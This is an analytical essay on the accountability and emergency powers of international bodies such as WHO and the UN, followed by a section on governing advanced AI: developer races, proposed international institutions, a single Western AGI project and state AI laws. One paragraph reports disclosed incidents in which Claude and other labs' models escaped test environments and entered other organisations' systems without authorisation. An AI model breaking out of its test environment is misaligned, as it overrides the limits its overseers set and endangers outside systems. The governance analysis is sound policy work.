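| Supervisory | Member states, through boards | Strong | Delay if the board must approve decisions; influence for powerful states |
| Fiscal | Funders | Strong | Independence from the largest payer |
| Legal | Courts | Usually weak, because of immunity | Slower and more cautious decisions |
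| Market | Investors and consumers | Weak unless the body borrows or sells | More attention to creditors than to people at risk |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Moderate, if it needs their help | Little delay, but peers may protect one another |
| Public reputational | Peers and the public | Real but haphazard | Less secrecy; fear of bold action |

Grant and Keohane conclude that bodies such as the World Bank are more accountable than most companies, campaigning groups and powerful states. Critics who call them unaccountable usually mean that they answer to the wrong people. The World Bank's board represents governments, the largest economies have the most votes, and senior officials who badly antagonised the United States have had to resign. A poor farmer whose land is flooded by a Bank-funded reservoir has no comparable influence.

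Giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision would be hard even in principle. Grant and Keohane point out that this rule would let anyone who buys petrol take part in the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. There is also not much of a world public to vote. In 1990s surveys covering 70 countries, only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

An agency for catastrophic risks would therefore answer mainly to the governments that supervise and fund it. This would restrain it from abusing most states but also make it reluctant to act against its largest contributor. The dismissal of the OPCW's first director-general shows how supervision can turn into control. Members could reduce this danger by giving the agency's head a single fixed term and allowing early dismissal only for misconduct confirmed by an independent tribunal.

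Courts are a weak substitute. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the UN has legal immunity. Years of bad publicity did what the lawsuits had not and led the UN Secretary-General to apologise in December 2016, but that was much too late to change how the UN handled the outbreak.

Public criticism can also push an organisation towards the wrong decisions. Grant and Keohane think that the World Bank, after fierce criticism of its large dams, may avoid even dams that would do more good than harm. Critics also make mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell wanted to sink contained 5,000 tonnes of oil. It later admitted that this was a great overestimate, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. An agency that warned of a dangerous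 virus would need similar checks from laboratories that did not depend on it for funding.

### Who declares an emergency and who ends it

Emergency powers let someone act faster or more widely than the normal rules allow, on the grounds that the danger requires it. Their safety depends largely on who declares the emergency, who uses the powers, and what ends them.

| Arrangement | Who declares | Who acts | What ends it |
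|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul, on the Senate's advice | The dictator | The end of the task, or six months |
| France, Article 16 | The president | The president | The president's decision |
| Germany, state of defence | Two-thirds of the lower house, with the upper house's consent | The government | A simple majority in both houses |
| US National Emergencies Act | The president | The president | A year without renewal, or a vote of Congress that survives a veto |
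| UN Security Council | The Council | The Council and member states | A date in the resolution, or a new vote open to veto |
| WHO | The director-general, after hearing experts | The director-general, by advising states | The director-general's decision |

The Roman Republic normally did not let dictators appoint themselves, and it limited their time in office. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, defeated an invading tribe and resigned after 16 days. The system lasted about three centuries, but the time limit worked only while others were strong enough to enforce it. Sulla, who had captured Rome with his army, became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

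Modern constitutions add oversight by parliaments and courts, with mixed results. When French generals in Algiers attempted a coup in April 1961, President Charles de Gaulle took emergency powers under Article 16. The coup collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for about five months. After terrorist attacks in November 2015, France declared a different kind of emergency, which parliament extended six times. It ended after two years, when a new law made several of its powers permanent.

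An American national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a signature. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and it was still in force 46 years later. More than 40 American emergencies are in force. Their age shows that an expiry date achieves little if the person who holds the power can extend it. It doesn't prove that the emergencies are abuses, because most of them support economic sanctions, many of which Congress favours. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions.

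International organisations seldom have written rules for emergencies. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that they take emergency powers anyway, in sudden "authority leaps". In his account, an organisation takes over work that belongs to another body or that nobody has assigned to it. It also overrides the rights of states or individuals, and defends both steps as necessary. For example, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze suspects' money. Until then, the Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, and countries had chosen which treaties to join. Only a minority had ratified a 1999 treaty with similar rules.

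International emergency powers differ from national ones because they need at least the silent consent of the most powerful states, so the burdens tend to fall on others. The United States largely wrote the 2001 resolution and had to change little at home, while some governments in smaller developing countries used the new laws against their domestic opponents.

Kreuder-Sonnen expects these powers to become permanent even more readily than national ones, because the states that benefit from them can often block their repeal and international courts are weak. The Security Council's order has no end date, and the Council has since issued similar ones on weapons of mass destruction and foreign fighters. The bodies that supervised bailouts during the euro crisis also kept much of their new power. But Kreuder-Sonnen chose his cases to show that the pattern exists, so they are not evidence of how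 common it is. The University of Jena's *Research Projects*, summarising his later work, adds that organisations lose such powers only when opponents manage to portray them as disproportionate.

### WHO in 2003 and 2009

WHO gained emergency powers after the SARS outbreak and lost some of them after the next one. SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in November 2002. Under regulations from 1969, WHO could publish information about an outbreak only if the affected government approved it, and China was withholding information. WHO's members had given it no power to issue travel warnings or publicly criticise governments, but it did both. In April 2003 it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, without consulting the authorities there. It issued such warnings for ten areas in all, including Toronto, and its director-general,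 Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China.

SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774, and by July 2003 WHO had announced that it had stopped spreading. Most governments regarded WHO's intervention as a success. It is harder to say how much the travel warnings contributed, because people with SARS are most infectious once they are visibly ill, so hospitals could stop the disease by isolating them. The warnings were easier to defend because they were only advice and because WHO withdrew the one for Toronto within a week, after Canadian officials protested.

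Kreuder-Sonnen would accept an emergency measure only if it is a last resort and achieves something important that a less harmful measure could not. He thinks WHO's conduct during SARS came closer to meeting this standard than the spending cuts imposed on Greece and other debtors in the euro crisis. He sets a stricter standard for making an emergency power permanent, which he thinks requires some form of democratic approval.

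In 2005 WHO's members wrote much of what Brundtland had done into the International Health Regulations. WHO can now use reports from sources other than governments. The director-general can declare an international emergency even if the affected country objects, but must first hear a committee of outside experts. The resulting recommendations do not bind states, and they lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. Governments therefore both approved and limited the new power, though many of them were not democratic. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, warn that an organisation with emergency powers can more easily treat the next problem as a security threat.

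Swine flu was the first test of the new rules. WHO declared an emergency in April 2009 and a pandemic in June. The pandemic declaration was worth a lot of money to vaccine manufacturers, because several governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine once WHO made it. The disease was milder than many experts had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses. A later study estimated that swine flu killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, which is comparable to ordinary seasonal influenza.

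WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts behind WHO's earlier influenza guidance had taken money from drug companies, and that WHO had not disclosed this. Critics also noticed that, shortly before the declaration, WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths". In 2011 a review by outside experts whom WHO had appointed found no evidence that companies had influenced the declaration, but criticised the secrecy and the poor handling of conflicts of interest. There was a good case for the declaration, because the virus was spreading widely on more than one continent when WHO declared a pandemic, but WHO had made its motives needlessly difficult to check.

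The backlash led to several restrictions on WHO's authority, according to E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*. WHO now names the experts on its emergency committees, and in 2013 it told countries to base their plans on their own assessment of the risk rather than on its global pandemic phases. Naming the experts seems to have reduced WHO's capacity very little, since it has still found people to serve and has declared emergencies over Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

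More seriously, accusations that WHO had exaggerated in 2009 may have made its officials timid. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The director-general could legally have declared one sooner without anyone's permission. After the earlier accusations, officials had an obvious reason to wait. But WHO had also cut its outbreak staff, and the affected countries feared for their trade, so it is impossible to say how much the accusations mattered.

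Consulting a committee can also cause delay. WHO's experts were divided over COVID-19 on 23 January 2020, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. During that week, confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818. The delay probably did less harm than these figures suggest, because many governments did little for weeks after the declaration. The committee cannot stop the director-general from declaring an emergency. In July 2022, Tedros declared one over mpox although committee members opposed doing so by nine to six.

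### The UN's Emergency Platform

WHO's emergency rules cover threats to health, but many other dangers have no similar rules. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an Emergency Platform for any sufficiently large global crisis. COVID-19 and later shocks had led to calls for the UN to do more in emergencies, but the Stimson Center (2024) notes that there were also demands to correct injustices in how the UN works.

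The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) described the platform as a set of procedures rather than a permanent body. In a crisis, it would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts, who would make commitments and accept responsibility for keeping them. Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to start it "automatically" after a shock of sufficient scale, severity and reach. These criteria had no numerical thresholds, so somebody would have had to judge when a crisis qualified, and the authority would have belonged to the Secretary-General and the UN system.

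Governments did not grant it. In the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, adopted in September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. According to the UN's progress-tracking page, *Action 54(a)*, an internal team and a short paper were ready by mid-2025, with consultations planned for the end of that year. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) notes that formal reviews of the pact are due by September 2028.

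The Secretary-General can already call people together without the platform, which limits the loss. In April 2022, Guterres set up a group on food, energy and finance without any standing authority, and the General Assembly welcomed it the next month. The platform would have made convening faster and more predictable, but participating agencies would still have answered to their own boards, and nobody could have forced a rich country to share its vaccines.

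### Do trusted governments do better?

A government that orders people to stay at home cannot police every household. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) examined which national characteristics were associated with lower rates of infection and death in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The study adjusted these rates for factors that governments could not quickly change, such as age, altitude and income, then compared them with measures of preparedness, health care, government and trust.

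Countries' scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Greater health-care capacity wasn't associated with better results on either measure. Higher trust in government and higher trust in other people were each associated with fewer infections, but not with a lower death rate among the infected. Bollyky and colleagues calculated what would have happened if these associations were causal and every country had at least Denmark's level of trust.

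| Type of trust | Reduction in global infections | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
| Trust in other people | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

These effects are very large, but the study was not designed to show causes. Trusting societies also tend to have less inequality and corruption, either of which could explain part of the result. Some of the trust surveys took place as late as 2021, so a government's success against the virus might have raised trust, rather than the reverse. The infection figures were estimates from a model, and the study left 60.6 per cent of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

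Trust is also different from accountability. People may trust a government that hides its failures, and in a dictatorship they may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they don't. The study found no significant association between electoral democracy and infections or deaths. Bollyky and colleagues tested 28 factors, so they set a strict significance threshold (p < 0.0018), which could have hidden a modest benefit. Lower corruption was associated with fewer infections, larger reductions in travel and, in richer countries, higher vaccination rates. That is the study's best evidence that honest government helps in a crisis, but it is little help in determining which form of oversight makes a government honest.

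The result on preparedness is open to dispute. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that higher preparedness scores were associated with fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age. Some of them had worked on one of the preparedness indices, so they had an interest in the result. But they also used a different outcome, total excess deaths, which may be easier to measure than infections. The *Lancet* study suggests that laboratories and stockpiles may achieve little if people ignore the government's advice, but it doesn't show that these resources are useless.

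### Limiting emergency powers

Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date, are the simplest safeguard and do not slow the response at the start of a crisis. They work badly if the person who holds the power can renew it, as in the United States. Suppose a power must be renewed every six months. If its holder renews it 95 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that it will still be in force after 20 renewal decisions, or about ten years. If a separate body renews it 70 per cent of the time, the chance is less than 0.1 per cent. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring parliament to approve each extension by a larger majority than the last, rising to 80 per cent, so that a small minority could eventually end the emergency.

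Any permanent member of the Security Council can keep an open-ended order in force by vetoing its repeal. If the order had a sunset clause, which sets an expiry date, any of them could instead end it by vetoing its renewal. Sunset clauses would suit orders that restrict people's rights but would harm bodies that investigate governments. In 2017, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team investigating chemical weapons attacks in Syria, which ended its work. Investigative bodies should usually continue until a majority votes to close them.

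If one body has the power to declare an emergency and another has the power to act, either can block a justified response as well as a mistaken one. For fast-moving dangers, it would be better to let an agency's director act alone for perhaps two weeks, then require a panel's approval to continue. The panel also has to be independent, because it would add little protection if it answered to the same powerful state as the agency.

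Reviewing emergency decisions afterwards causes the least delay, and it can catch both corruption and honest mistakes. But reviewers who examine only declared emergencies will find false alarms and miss the times when nobody acted, so officials will learn to wait. Reviewers should also examine some of the warnings that the institution dismissed and judge whether it was right to dismiss them. A review also cannot undo an irreversible decision, such as releasing an engineered virus to spread immunity. Emergency powers should exclude such steps, or require several independent bodies to agree beforehand, even if that takes longer.

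A narrow mandate limits the damage an institution can do with its powers, but it may not cover a danger that nobody foresaw. The risk of a broad mandate depends on what the institution is allowed to do. The Emergency Platform would have covered almost any kind of crisis, but this would have been fairly safe because it could only have brought people together and asked for commitments. An agency that could close laboratories by force would need a much shorter list of permitted reasons for acting. In an unfamiliar emergency, it could still publish a warning and ask its members for new powers with an expiry date.

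## Central and dispersed control of advanced AI

Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, but no international inspectorate for chemical weapons opened until 1997. Governments may have much less time to decide who should control advanced AI. People could use a powerful model to design a germ or attack a power grid, and developers could also lose control of a model, which could then cause unintended harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause such harm.

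### Careless developers, races and safety research

Preventing accidents is close to a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose six companies build very powerful models. Five each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the sixth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 14.4 per cent a year. If the five careful companies halve their risk, this falls to 12.2 per cent. If only the careless one halves its risk, it falls to 9.7 per cent. An agreement that the careless company refuses to join therefore leaves out the source of most of the risk.

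Smaller accidents have already happened at leading companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments.

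Races between developers call for mutual restraint. A company that spends six extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each may release its models sooner than it would like. A government can solve this at home by making every company do the tests. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, as the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar told UN News, and no government can require tests in both countries. An agreement would need to persuade only these two countries, and each could credibly threaten to speed up if the other did, provided it could see what the other was doing.

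More developers will probably have to hold back as training gets cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years. Restraint by today's leading developers would then allow time to build defences, but other developers could before long train a model with the same ability.

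Safety research is mostly a best-effort task, since one team can discover a method that everyone else copies. But the method helps only if the team publishes it and other developers use it, and the least careful developer may be the last to adopt it.

### Four possible institutions

Ho and colleagues described four bodies that could manage advanced AI internationally. The group included Bengio and several people who worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Governments have so far built only one of the four bodies in roughly the form proposed.

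| Body | Task | Precedent | Expected difficulty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Agree on the benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to assess; political pressure | UN panel of 40 experts |
| Standards and inspection body | Set safety standards and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; nuclear inspectors | Slow decisions; persuading states to join | No global body; some national and state laws |
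| Access body | Help poorer countries use advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones | No global body |
| Joint safety project | Pool researchers and computing power | CERN | Getting access to companies' models | No joint laboratory; national institutes share some work |

The UN panel works much faster than the IPCC but relies on less evidence. Ho and colleagues note that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The UN panel's 40 experts finished their report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The panel was probably right to hurry, because an assessment that took the IPCC's usual six or seven years would describe models that nobody used any more.

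A standards body could ask states to report on themselves, check that national regulators do their job, or inspect large data centres itself. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the checks become more intrusive. But training an advanced model currently takes so much computing power that it would be easier for inspectors to find than a germ in a vaccine factory. Inspectors would still need the right to visit sites that a government had not declared, a right that nuclear inspectors did not use in Iraq until after the Gulf War.

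One way to make states join comes from aviation. Many countries refuse flights from places whose safety oversight falls short of international standards, and Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly refuse AI products from places the body had not certified. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked similarly. An import ban would put pressure on a company that wants foreign customers, but very little on an army that builds a model for its own use.

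Including more states would also take more time. Ho and colleagues think a small group of leading states may have to deal with urgent risks first, although outsiders might then be reluctant to accept rules they had no part in writing. Cihon, Maas and Kemp pointed out a similar trade-off in 2020.

An access body could offer its models as a reward for accepting safety rules. Some countries may not need the reward, because they can already download models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that open-source AI lets developing countries adapt the technology to local needs, according to Wang and Chen (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. He also said that these countries lack the capacity to assess and audit AI systems. Publishing weights spreads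 the technology without an institution, but nobody can recall the weights if a model turns out to be dangerous.

A joint safety project would need access to models that belong to companies, whereas physicists at CERN own their particle accelerator. Ho and colleagues also doubt it would be worthwhile to draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence how those models are built.

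### One leading project or several

Some people want Western governments to merge their countries' most advanced AI work into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how a single project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

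A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. But regulation could also slow the race, and competition improves safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the West pooled its computing power, it might gain a large enough lead to pause for several months at the most dangerous point. China might respond by merging its own projects, in which case the lead could stay the same or shrink. Western politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause.

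A single project would have fewer systems to protect from spies and more government help in protecting them. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and perhaps earlier. Forethought expects it to be better at keeping model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive for a serious attack.

The main argument against merging AI projects is that it would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has the expertise to notice misconduct by the others and a reason to expose it, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best system to itself. It would also work closely with the president, and a few insiders might secretly train the system to serve one person. A government could write checks into the project's rules, but Forethought points out that the people in charge could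 drop them later without losing customers to a competitor.

Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The judgement depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. Forethought puts that chance below 10 per cent. If a merger cut this risk by a quarter but added a 4 per cent chance of an equally bad dictatorship, it would not be worth it at an original risk of 8 per cent, because it would remove only 2 percentage points. At an original risk of 40 per cent, it would remove 10 points and clearly be worth it. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce the risk much.

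Critics replied that Forethought had left out an important reason to merge. In terms of Bostrom's urn, every project that builds AGI draws another ball, and one misaligned system could be enough for disaster. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one does so rises to 23 per cent with five projects. The objection is serious, but these figures exaggerate it because the companies use similar methods. If one fails to align its system, the others will probably make the same mistake. A merged project could also take a larger risk than any company would, because it would have all of their computing power.

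Another critic thought the most important effect of a central project would be to make AI progress much slower. A slower Western project would give everyone more time for safety only if rivals such as China slowed down too. There was also disagreement about security. More projects might mean more people who could leak secrets, but a merged project might employ just as many, and the US government could perhaps protect two to five projects well.

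Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of its suggestions is to keep several companies but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Given the arguments above, I think this is better than a merger, because the body could stop a careless company without having a powerful model of its own to misuse.

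### Intelsat as a model

An AI project owned by several countries might avoid putting one government in charge. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites.

The United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the Americans needed some European support. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so the Europeans could only delay a decision.

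Intelsat took only two years to set up because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for a later agreement. Its satellites covered the world by 1969. The later agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on this history. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. The other eight founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training the most capable ("frontier") models outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would receive cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

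The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to "kill switches" that shut down the data centres.

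These physical safeguards go further than anything Intelsat had, but half of the data centres would be on American soil. A president determined to take over could send soldiers to disconnect the switches, then train a new model on the captured chips even without the old weights. The safeguards would make a takeover slower and more obvious, which might deter one, but the other founders could not reverse it if it happened.

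Intelsat is also weak evidence that voting rules can restrain a superpower, because its members made most decisions unanimously and so seldom tested the rules. AGI would matter far more to armies than telephone calls did. However, America's allies have more bargaining power now, because the United States could launch satellites without them but depends on a Dutch company for the machines that make advanced chips.

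Forethought's 2026 note tentatively prefers this project to private development under regulation, whereas its 2024 note leaned against a merger. Both notes warn of one country ending up in control, but they differ on whether a coalition would restrain the United States better than competing companies would. Another proposal would leave AI with companies but encourage people worldwide to buy shares in them, under rules set by governments. That would spread the profits, though a small shareholder in Kenya could do little to stop a company that used its AI to seize power.

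### What existing bodies can compel

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel published its preliminary report a few days earlier. The panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to prevent harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

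The Dialogue was the UN's first forum on AI governance open to every member state. Delegates discussed safety, human rights, scientific cooperation and the gap between rich and poor countries. They will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

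The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 started work on a voluntary process for testing advanced models, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* explains. It gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before their developers release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

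On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

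The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

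An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The White House could ask for AI audits to be arranged the same way, although few people yet have the skills to audit an advanced model.

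State laws have more force. The table compares them with the other arrangements and with the European Union's AI Act.

| Arrangement | Main demands | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Shared evidence and discussion | Nothing |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | Nothing |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury), protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
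| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and audits |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | Compliance, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

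*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes the New York and California rules. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The American fines are small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a developer's annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it would be 0.002 per cent, while the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. The state laws may achieve more by protecting employees who report dangers and giving prosecutors written commitments to enforce against companies than by imposing fines.

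Overlapping laws have caused less trouble with AI than they did with HFCs, because a company can satisfy both New York and California by meeting the shorter deadline for each incident. The strictest rule can therefore become national practice unless Congress overrides it. This helps against a careless American developer but does nothing to slow a race with China, and no existing body has the power to restrain both countries.

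### Before or after a crisis

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW while it removed Syria's chemical weapons. But Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

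Several of Robinson and Üzümcü's precedents support Chatham House's argument. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons after a massacre and a threat of air strikes. WHO's members gave it emergency powers after SARS, and nuclear inspectors gained wider access after missing Iraq's secret programme. But a crisis doesn't guarantee agreement, as the Baruch Plan failed less than two years after Hiroshima. And governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before its loss had killed many people.

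An AI crisis could make cooperation harder. If a model shut down a country's hospitals, that country's government might blame a rival and speed up its military work. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the United States and China were already moving apart in 2026. If the first serious accident were a permanent loss of control, nobody could write better rules afterwards.

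Governments can still prepare for a smaller crisis. Forethought published its draft treaty partly in case political opinion suddenly changes. Intelsat's founders signed a short interim agreement and left much to be settled later. The United States and China could similarly begin by promising to tell each other about their largest training runs and any serious accidents, then negotiate over inspections once they had some experience of whether the other kept its word.
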